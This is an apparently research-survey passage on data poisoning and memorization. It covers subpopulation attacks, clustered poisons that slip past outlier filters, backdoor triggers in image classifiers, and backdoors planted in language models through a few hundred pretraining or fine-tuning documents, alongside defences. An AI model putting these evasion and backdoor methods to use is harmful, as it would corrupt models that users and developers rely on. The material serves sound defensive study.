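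For linear models, a group's size seems to matter little to how hard it is to poison. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 12,317 groups in synthetic two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset. They measured difficulty as the smallest amount of poison, relative to the whole training set, that made a linear classifier misclassify half of a group. Difficulty did not correlate significantly with the group's size or with the clean model's accuracy on it.

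For each group, Rose and colleagues looked for a straight boundary that misclassified at least half of the group while fitting the clean data as well as possible. The less this boundary increased the loss on the clean data, the fewer poisons the attack needed. A straight boundary that misclassifies a group surrounded by its own class also misclassifies many other points, so such a group is harder to attack than one at the edge of the data. In one data set with well-separated classes, the number of poisons needed ranged from 5% to 36% of the number of clean points, depending on the group.

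These findings do not contradict the deep-network results, because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues set the amount of poison in proportion to the group's size, so larger groups received more. The linear experiments measured the total amount of poison needed. A linear boundary also cannot enclose a group in the middle of the data, however many of its labels are wrong, while a deep network may be able to.

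### How many poisons a prediction can withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit that applies to each test input separately. Let $r$ be the number of clean training examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the input reliably. The conjecture is that, with a training set of size $n$, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of

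$$\frac{n}{r}$$

poisoned examples for that input. The attacker knows the true distribution and can remove clean examples as well as add false ones. Beyond the limit, such an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of guessing.

The reasoning is that a learner needs about $r$ examples to learn the case. If more than about $n/r$ of the $n$ training examples are poisoned, a random sample of $r$ examples will on average contain at least one poison. With 50,000 training examples, an input that takes 500 examples to learn could withstand about 100 poisons, and one that takes 25,000 could withstand about two. The constants are unknown, so these figures only show how the limit scales.

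The conjecture has been proved for a few simple tasks, including one in which each of $m$ equally common inputs has a label unrelated to the others. A learner then needs on the order of $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input, and the attacker needs to corrupt only the roughly $n/m$ training examples of that input. If each input stands for a subpopulation, $n/m$ matches the $n/k$ in the theorem on locally dependent learners. The other proofs cover matching clusters to class names and classifying points drawn from spherical normal distributions.

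The small groups that resisted poisoning need not contradict this, because a group can be rare without being hard to learn. If general signs of toxicity are enough to classify a toxic comment about Buddhists, the model can learn those signs from thousands of other comments, and $r$ is small. The conjecture predicts the least tolerance for inputs whose labels no other group helps to predict. In Feldman's account, these are the inputs for which memorizing a single example improves accuracy.

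A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if it uses the most data-efficient learner. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. One added poison can affect only one part and so only one vote. Wang and colleagues augmented the images so that models learned better from small parts, which let them split the data into more parts. At similar accuracy, the defence then provably withstood roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. But the majority vote also overrules the one model that has seen the only example of a rare type, so the defence loses the benefit of memorizing that example.

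### Clusters that pass outlier filters

Clustering can also help an attacker avoid detection. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested filters that remove unusual points before training. One filter discards points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. It catches an isolated poison, but six or more poisons placed close together pass because they are one another's nearest neighbours. Filters that discard points far from the centre of their class are harder to evade this way, because adding 3% poison barely moves the centre. The attacker therefore has to place the poison within the distance those filters allow.

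For some linear models, an attacker can concentrate the poisons without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if a set of poisons can lead a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression to certain parameters, then copies of just two distinct points, one for each class, can do the same. The proof assumes that the filter stays fixed and accepts a convex set of locations for each class, and it allows fractional numbers of copies. Adding a little random noise to the copies gets them past a filter that removes duplicates.

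With 3% added poison, and despite the filters, the attacks raised a linear model's test error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam detection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. These are damage ratios of 7 and 5.7. The results do not carry over directly to deep networks, since a flexible model might fit two tight clusters of poison with two small regions, without changing the rest of its decision boundary.

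One of their observations about linear models does support the idea that memorization buffers against poisoning. Although stronger regularization reduces the influence of any single point, it can make an attack more harmful because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points.

Filters based on training loss have a different weakness when poisons outnumber clean points in a subpopulation. One such defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and drops the points the model fits worst. In an artificial example from Jagielski and colleagues, an attacker adds 30 poisons to a subpopulation of 20 clean points. The model starts to follow the poisons, so the clean points have higher loss. TRIM then removes the clean points, which makes the damage worse.

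On UTKFace, with two poisons per clean example, the TRIM defence reduced the damage in one cluster from 48% to 0% but increased it in another from 24% to 26%. Activation clustering, a defence that looks for unusual groups in the network's representation, found every poison in another attack on the same data. But it also discarded a quarter of the training set, and the damage to the attacked cluster fell only from 22% to 19%.

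## Scattered poisons that share a pattern

Scattered poisons can also defeat the buffer if they share a feature and a wrong label, like the ringed points on the plane in the first example.

### A common vector on thirty relabelled points

In the earlier example with 1,000 training points and a million coordinates, the attacker flipped 30 labels, and the classifier fitted each one through that point's own noise. Now suppose all 30 points belong to class +1, and the attacker relabels them −1 and adds the same vector $v$, of length $a$ and random direction, to each. The points are still as scattered as before, with any two about 1,414 apart, because adding the same vector to both doesn't change the difference between them.

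The 30 noise vectors point in unrelated directions, but the 30 copies of $v$ add up:

$$w = 940\,\mu - 30\,v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat y_i \xi_i.$$

A new input of class +1 that carries $v$ then has an average score for its true class of about

$$188{,}000 - 30a^2.$$

This turns negative once $a$ exceeds about 79, or 8% of a typical input's length of 1,000. If only one of the 30 points carried the vector, $a$ would have to exceed about 434. Scores vary between inputs with a standard deviation of about 34,400, so the errors set in over a range of lengths:

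| Length of the common vector | Error on class +1 inputs that carry it | Error on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 in a billion | 21 in a billion |
| 50 | 0.05% | 22 in a billion |
| 79 | about 50% | 23 in a billion |
| 100 | 99.9% | 24 in a billion |

Inputs of class −1 that carry the vector are safe, since it pushes them further towards their correct label.

The memorization score shows that the classifier has learned a rule. With $a$ = 100, leaving one marked point out of training still leaves 29 copies of $v$, and the classifier predicts its wrong label with 99.8% probability. The point's memorization score is therefore close to zero.

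The classifier had ample capacity to store the 30 marked points as exceptions, and in a sense it did. Each point's own noise adds 1,000,000 to the score of its wrong label, while the common vector adds only 300,000. But the common vector can also appear in new inputs, where that noise is absent. Spare capacity lets the classifier memorize the poisons, but it doesn't stop the classifier from also learning the vector they share.

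Clean data gives little protection either. With 100,000 coordinates instead of a million, the correct labels outweighed 30 unmarked flips, but the threshold for the common vector $v$ is still 79 because it doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. No clean point carries $v$, so no correct label counts directly against the attacker's rule. If 30 correctly labeled points of class +1 also carried $v$, their contributions would cancel those of the poisons, but a defender would have to know $v$ to add such points.

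### Why clean accuracy does not reveal the poison

The poisons cause errors on inputs that carry the pattern, and an ordinary test set contains none. In the example, 3% poison has a damage ratio of practically zero, which is the best result the buffer could produce. But the attacker can still change the prediction on almost any input of class +1. Unchanged clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has neutralized its poisons. A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, because a drop might reveal the attack.

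Real networks show the same gap. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested ten backdoor attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The simplest, BadNets, marks training images with a small visible pattern and gives them all the attacker's label. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned this way, the network assigned 100% of marked test images to the attacker's class. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, versus 89.1% after training on clean data. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, BadNets also had a 100% success rate, and clean accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.4%.

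Attacks can succeed with a smaller share of poison. Li and colleagues compared six attacks at different poisoning rates, and four had success rates of nearly 100% with 0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 250 images, poisoned. A few succeeded with only 50 or 100 images.

Tests for the shared pattern, rather than for accuracy, may still find the poison. In the worked example, the inner product of two unmarked points of the same class is about 200, give or take 1,000. If both points carry a common vector of length 100, it is about 10,200.

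### Spare capacity as an opening for backdoors

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when a learning problem has excess capacity. They consider two classes and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed family that includes the true classifier $h^*$. The attacker takes examples of one class, applies a change that doesn't alter their true class, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set.

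Their measure of spare capacity is the *memorization capacity*. It is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the family can label in every possible way without giving up accuracy on ordinary data. For each choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family must contain a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal D}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1,$$

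where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. Unlike the memorization score, which describes one training example, this capacity describes a whole learning problem.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those the attacker can produce by applying one allowed change to every input of a class. An attack that works however many clean examples the learner has exists if and only if the memorization capacity for such sets is at least one. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ different backdoors at once.

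The number of poisons that guarantees success is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the share of marked inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear, so the poisons can be a vanishing share of the training set. But the guarantee can require far more poisons than an attacker needs in practice. For flat boundaries, VC is roughly the number of coordinates, a million in the worked example, where 30 poisons were enough.

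Overparameterized linear classifiers are the clearest vulnerable case. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, and the third, height, is zero for all ordinary inputs. The data determine how the classifier uses the other two coordinates, but not how it responds to height. An attacker can give some training points a nonzero height and relabel them, and the learner can fit them by using height without changing how it classifies ordinary inputs. In general, if ordinary inputs fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, the attacker can use a random direction without knowing where the data lie.

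Poisons that share a pattern cannot work when ordinary inputs fully determine the classifier. Manoj and Blum give the example of flat boundaries through the origin, with inputs spread throughout a solid convex region. Any boundary other than the true one would misclassify some ordinary inputs, so the memorization capacity is zero. Having many coordinates therefore does not by itself make a problem vulnerable.

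By the same reasoning, the worked example has a capacity of zero, because noise spreads its inputs in every direction. The attack still works there because 1,000 points are too few to determine the boundary in a million dimensions, and because the example allows three extra errors per billion ordinary inputs. The theorem allows none and requires the attack to work with any amount of clean data. With 100,000 training points and still only 30 poisons, the common vector would need a length of about 816, which is no longer a small change.

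These results complicate the first premise of the buffer, because the capacity to store harmless exceptions can also store a backdoor. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches $s$ times across that range, and the learner's classifiers can switch up to $d$ times. Two spare switches can isolate a single point, so the memorization capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Memorizing such a point affects practically no ordinary input, but the point becomes a backdoor if the attacker can turn other inputs into it.

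Restricting the learner can expose an attack. Suppose the attacker's change is no larger than the margin between the clean data and the best flat boundary, and the learner considers only boundaries with at least that margin. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough poison in the training set, none of those boundaries fits every example, and the failure to fit is a sign that something is wrong. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also reports experiments in which some training settings gave both high clean accuracy and resistance to backdoors.

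### How early networks learn the pattern

Networks usually fit random wrong labels late in training, but they often learn poisons with a shared pattern early. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. In all nine, the loss on the poisons fell much faster than the loss on clean examples in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The three exceptions were an attack that overlays a faint wave pattern on the image and two that work through the network's internal features. The loss tended to drop faster for more successful attacks.

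Gradients from patterned poisons can reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that gradients from poisoned examples were much more consistent than those from clean ones, especially in early epochs, and also larger. The proposed reason is that the poisons all share one target class, while clean examples belong to many.

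A defender can use this early drop to find the poisons. Li and colleagues' method holds the loss of ordinary examples near a fixed level during early training, so the poisons stand out by their lower loss. It sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to unlearn them. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with clean accuracy at 84.8%. The defence works because the poisons share a rule, so unlearning a small sample of them weakens the whole attack. If the poisons were isolated, unlearning some of them would not counter the others.

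Later work found that the early drop in loss on poisons depends on the attack and on the number of poisons. *BackdoorBench* reports cases in which the loss on BadNets poisons fell more slowly than on clean examples, although the backdoor eventually worked. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, trained networks on seven attacks separately and found that the networks learned some faster than clean data and others more slowly. One attack, which blends random noise into images, was harder to learn than clean examples when it made up a small share of CIFAR-10 and easier when it made up a large share.

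In the worked example, the pull towards the attacker's rule is also proportional to the number of poisons that carry the vector. With few poisons, a network may learn common features first and the pattern much later. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) gives this explanation for tests with 100 patterned poisons, 0.2% of the training set. On CIFAR-100, attacks using one type of pattern still succeeded almost 100% of the time under standard training. The rate was 0% with the paper's modified loss, which is designed to limit the fitting of wrong labels. Late learning is therefore not evidence that the network has stored the poisons as harmless exceptions, though methods that suppress late memorization may help.

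Defences that rely on early learning can fail when this pattern changes. In single-attack tests on CIFAR-10 by Alex and colleagues, the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* left the average attack success rate at 81.3%, compared with 79.2% without any defence. A smaller share of poison may be one reason, since even all seven attacks combined made up only about 8% of the data. The researchers' own defence compares each example's loss over time with that of 250 trusted examples and removes those that differ most, whether the network learns them unusually fast or slowly. It reduced the average attack success rate to 4.0% in the same tests, but it discards 40% of the training set, and the researchers warn that it may remove valid examples from rare groups.

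Fine-tuning also changes the order of learning. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The classifier learned BadNets poisons about as fast as clean data and blended-image poisons more slowly. When they applied the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* to BadNets on GTSRB, the 1,960 examples with the lowest loss included no poisons, although the backdoor succeeded on 91% of marked images without a defence.

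Some recent defences still depend on the loss or on early learning. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a reference model to specialize increasingly in the backdoor, then uses that model's loss to separate poisons from clean data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the network an extra branch intended to absorb the poisons early. An attack optimized to keep the poisons out of that branch had a success rate of only 0.01% under the defence. The optimized pattern apparently did not carry over to a new training run.

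### Rule and rote in language models

Generalization from poisons is easier to see in language models, because their outputs can contain words that the poisons did not. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all came from one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their responses mentioned terms from a category the attacker had chosen. The task was the shared feature, so there was no separate trigger.

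The table gives the results for poems when each poisoned response contained five mentions. An attack succeeded if the output contained any term from the category.

| Category | Different terms in the poison | Different terms in the outputs (average) | Share of output terms not in the poison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, 1970–2025 | 7 | 39 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Bird species | 3 | 12 | 75% | 51.4% |
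| Central American countries | 2 | 5 | 52% | 59.4% |
| Male pop singers | 3 | 7 | 53% | 12.7% |

When the poison contained years, the models learned something like "mention a year". They used most of the 56 possible years, and a large majority of the ones they used most often were not in the poison. When the poison contained singers, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen, and many produced no new name. The 53% in the table doesn't reflect this because it counts each different name once, however rarely it appears.

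Part of the contrast comes from the success rates. Each model wrote 500 poems, so about 390 contained a year and only about 64 contained a singer's name, which left less opportunity for the names to vary. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the categories, since years form a small, regular set while names are numerous and varied.

When every poisoned response used the same singer's name, that name appeared in 50.4% of the new poems. The models had memorized the name but had learned a general rule about when to use it, so repeating it is still not the kind of exception that the buffer requires.

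Standard tests again showed little difference between the original and poisoned models. Sun and colleagues ran both on three common benchmarks, and scores changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point, sometimes upwards. The attacker's terms appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on unrelated tasks.

Model size had no significant relationship with the success of these attacks, but success rates differed greatly between training methods. Across three models, the attacks succeeded an average of 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% of the time when the researchers trained all parameters. The researchers suggest that full training dilutes the poison's influence. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, so the difference may not come from the number of trainable parameters alone.

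Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned pretraining documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoored models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

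## Language models that cannot store all their training data

The buffer requires spare capacity, which image classifiers usually have but language models usually lack during pretraining. In this first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The text contains far more information than the model's weights can hold, and the model trains on most of it only once or a few times.

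### Storage capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized part of a sequence $x_i$ gives it a higher probability $p(x_i)$, which means that the sequence compresses to fewer bits. The amount stored from $N$ sequences is

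$$704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2\frac{1}{p(x_i)}.$$

In models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this total rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge.

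The table applies the 3.6-bit figure to four large models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives three of the training sizes, and Morris and colleagues give the training size for Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Storage per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.18 bits |
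| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 0.017 bits |
| OLMo-7B (2024) | 2.46 trillion | 351 | 0.010 bits |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.002 bits |

Suppose 2 bits per token remain unpredictable even with a good general knowledge of language. The training text of Llama 3 8B would then contain 30 trillion bits that the model could only memorize, but its weights can hold about 29 billion, or a thousandth as many. The gap is so large that the disagreement over bits per parameter matters little. In contrast, the small Inception network that fitted 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels had to store at most 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

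A language model that cannot store all its training data still has room for a few poisoned documents. At 2 bits per token, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take up 500,000 bits, or 0.002% of the capacity of Llama 3 8B. But unlike a classifier that trains to zero error, a language model finishes pretraining with a loss far above zero on most of its text, so it doesn't have to memorize any particular poisoned document.

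### Memorized or forgotten

A stray bad document can be harmless to a language model for two reasons. The model may memorize it as an exception, as the buffer requires, or the document may move the weights slightly and later text may undo the change. Performance on ordinary text would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the model on the document itself. A model that has memorized the document will have a lower loss on it than on comparable documents left out of training, and may be able to complete it word for word. If the model has forgotten it, the losses will be about the same.

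Asking a model to complete a passage is a less sensitive test of memorization than measuring its loss on that passage. Morris and colleagues found cases where loss identified training passages almost perfectly, although the model could not complete any of them. A model can also complete a passage it has not memorized. After training on enough text without duplicates, the models in their study completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

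The loss test also weakens as the training set grows. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in training data cut the test's score from 96 to 55, where 50 is chance. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that the test would do no better than chance on models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter. These results are for average passages, so an unusual poisoned document might still stand out.

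Bordt and colleagues observed forgetting directly by inserting benchmark questions into pretraining text and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar held-out questions. After training on about 40 tokens per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters scored 18 percentage points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on the held-out ones. After about 300 tokens per parameter, the difference was too small to detect.

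In another run, the model saw all the questions between the first and second Chinchilla of training data. After about five more Chinchillas of clean text, it had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. With OLMo-7B, four exposures partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared in the first 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$ and $\lambda$ the decay setting, the direct contribution of an update at step $t$ shrinks by the end of training at step $T$ to a share

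$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s\lambda) \approx \exp\left(-\lambda\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\eta_s\right).$$

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model for 300,000 steps with weight decay λ = 0.1 and a cosine learning rate schedule from 0.0006 to 0.00006. Weight decay alone would leave about 0.005% of the first update at the end of training, and about 9% of an update from the midpoint. Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting is faster. The general patterns of language survive because later text keeps reinforcing them, which doesn't happen for a stray document.

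Forgetting gives less protection against poisons that recur. Models overfitted most to questions they saw repeatedly throughout training, even more than to those they saw near the end. An attacker who spreads similar documents through the training text gets the same reinforcement. This may be one reason the 250 backdoor documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues worked regardless of the amount of clean data.

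### Random tokens in pretraining text

Ru and colleagues added random tokens to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 8 billion tokens, and pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the mixture. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data and by about 1% when it made up 20%. After 100,000 steps, a model with 774 million parameters had a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without noise.

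The smaller model could not have memorized the noise. At 5% noise, the data contained about 420 million random tokens, each carrying up to 15.6 bits, or 6.6 billion bits in total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 450 million bits, or 7% of that. Its loss on the noise indeed fell very slowly, although training was long enough for more than 20 passes through the data.

The theoretical explanation assumes that random sequences and real text never overlap, so the model's predictions after a random sequence don't affect its predictions on real text. If the share of noise is small enough, the model with the lowest loss on the mixture also has the lowest loss on clean text. A false statement in fluent English breaks this assumption because it starts like ordinary text. The experiment therefore shows that models tolerate gibberish they can't store, but it doesn't show that they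 tolerate poisoned text.

The loss also does not always reflect damage to later tasks. Ru and colleagues froze each pretrained model and trained a small classifier on its output for four text-classification tasks. They also tested a second kind of noise, with token numbers drawn from a bell curve.

| Noise in pretraining | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, two-layer classifier |
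|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% bunched | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Evenly spread noise made almost no difference. The model with bunched noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one with the same amount of evenly spread noise, yet its accuracy with a linear classifier was 1.4 points below the clean model's. Bunched noise has a pattern that a model can learn, and the model did reach a lower loss on it. But the drop in accuracy disappeared with a two-layer classifier, and each kind and amount of noise had only one pretrained model, so this is weak evidence that learnable noise does more harm.

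### The cost of forced memorization

A language model memorizes a passage if it is repeated often enough in training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest copies of a small subset. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that the copies made up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than a 340-million-parameter model would have done without repeated data.

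The repeated text was ordinary, so wrong content did not cause the damage. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. A model that sees a large subset only a few times doesn't memorize it, and a tiny subset takes little capacity to memorize even if the model sees it thousands of times. In between, performance on new text was worst when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, as in double descent. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorization at this point uses up a large share of the model's capacity.

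A rough estimate suggests that storing the repeated data explains only part of the drop in performance. The repeated subset had 100 million tokens. If each carried 4 bits that the model could not otherwise predict (about the per-token loss of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model), memorizing them all would take 400 million bits. That is 14% of the capacity of an 800-million-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter, but the model's performance fell to that of a model less than half its size.

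Memorization also seems to damage general abilities. When repeated data made up 3% of the training set, the most harmful number of repeats hurt performance on new text no more than a 15% cut in model size would. It hurt the ability to copy a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the input as much as cutting the model to a third of its parameters would. It also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

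*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) supports the general conclusion in a different setting, where models go through their whole dataset several times. The harm from repetition grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and it was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. Models still learned something from repeated tokens, but they also overfit more and more. This suggests that a poisoner may be able to harm a model by repeating content, even if the content is true, simply because repetition makes the model memorize.

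### How language models fit wrong labels

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. It had ample room to memorize the 2,000 wrong sums, since they amount to roughly 25,000 bits and the model has about 3 million parameters.

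Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all mislabeled sums, and only later switched to the wrong labels. Even then, it computed the correct digit internally. Du and colleagues converted each layer's output into a prediction. At the second-to-last layer, about 50% of the predictions on mislabeled sums were correct and about 10% matched the wrong label. At the last layer, almost none were correct and nearly all matched the wrong label.

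The model made these exceptions by adjusting neurons it already used for addition. One neuron was active for sums including those between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data labeled 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the model memorized this label, the neuron's activation on that problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, though its overall activation pattern changed little. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' earlier activations, the model mostly stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but still solved new sums.

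In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal representation made it worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored those answers without working out who the mentor was. Memorization therefore relied partly on the same steps as reasoning. This fits the buffer hypothesis that a network can add local exceptions while leaving the rule intact, but it doesn't fit the idea that the exceptions are stored in a separate place.

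A network can learn the correct rule and still give wrong answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. When trained on clean data, such networks represent numbers as waves, and each neuron's weights follow mainly one frequency. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly, although the original network's output was badly corrupted. The frequencies they removed mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

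Filtering by frequency therefore separated the rule from the exceptions, but dividing the network into two groups of neurons did so much less well. The filter also requires knowing what the correct rule looks like, which nobody does for ordinary text. In these experiments, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, the reverse of what Du and colleagues observed. Liu and Lu link this to computing each update from the entire training set, which can give mislabeled examples a stronger individual signal.

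Larger language models also seem to share resources between memorization and other abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to reduce recitation of training text by removing certain directions from the weights, but this also harms arithmetic and the recall of facts. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) instead describes a training method that stores repeated sequences in neurons set aside for them. In small models trained on simple stories, this kept most of the memorization out of the other neurons. The method worked less well when a sequence wasn't assigned the same neurons every time it appeared.

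### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Pretrained models have spare capacity again during fine-tuning, when they train further on a small dataset for a particular task. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels carry at most 10,000 bits. Even a LoRA adapter with a million trainable parameters could hold 3.6 million bits if the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter applied to it.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests in which models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data with some labels flipped.

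| Accuracy with flipped labels | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% label noise, the damage ratios are between 0.03 and 0.19, far below the ratio of about 1 for image classifiers that had memorized their wrong labels. For GPT-2 and Qwen2, the ratio rises steeply with the noise, as it does for a majority vote among neighbours. This suggests that correct labels outweighed the wrong ones, though accuracy alone can't show how many wrong labels each model fitted. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% noise than with clean labels, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

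The same paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, in which LoRA and similar methods withstood wrong labels better than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorize, but under the buffer hypothesis that limit should make them less robust.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can do much more damage than these label flips. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became much worse in both technical performance and safety after fine-tuning on data in which as little as 10% of the answers were incorrect. The damage may be greater because incorrect answers written to sound plausible share a pattern, which random flips lack.
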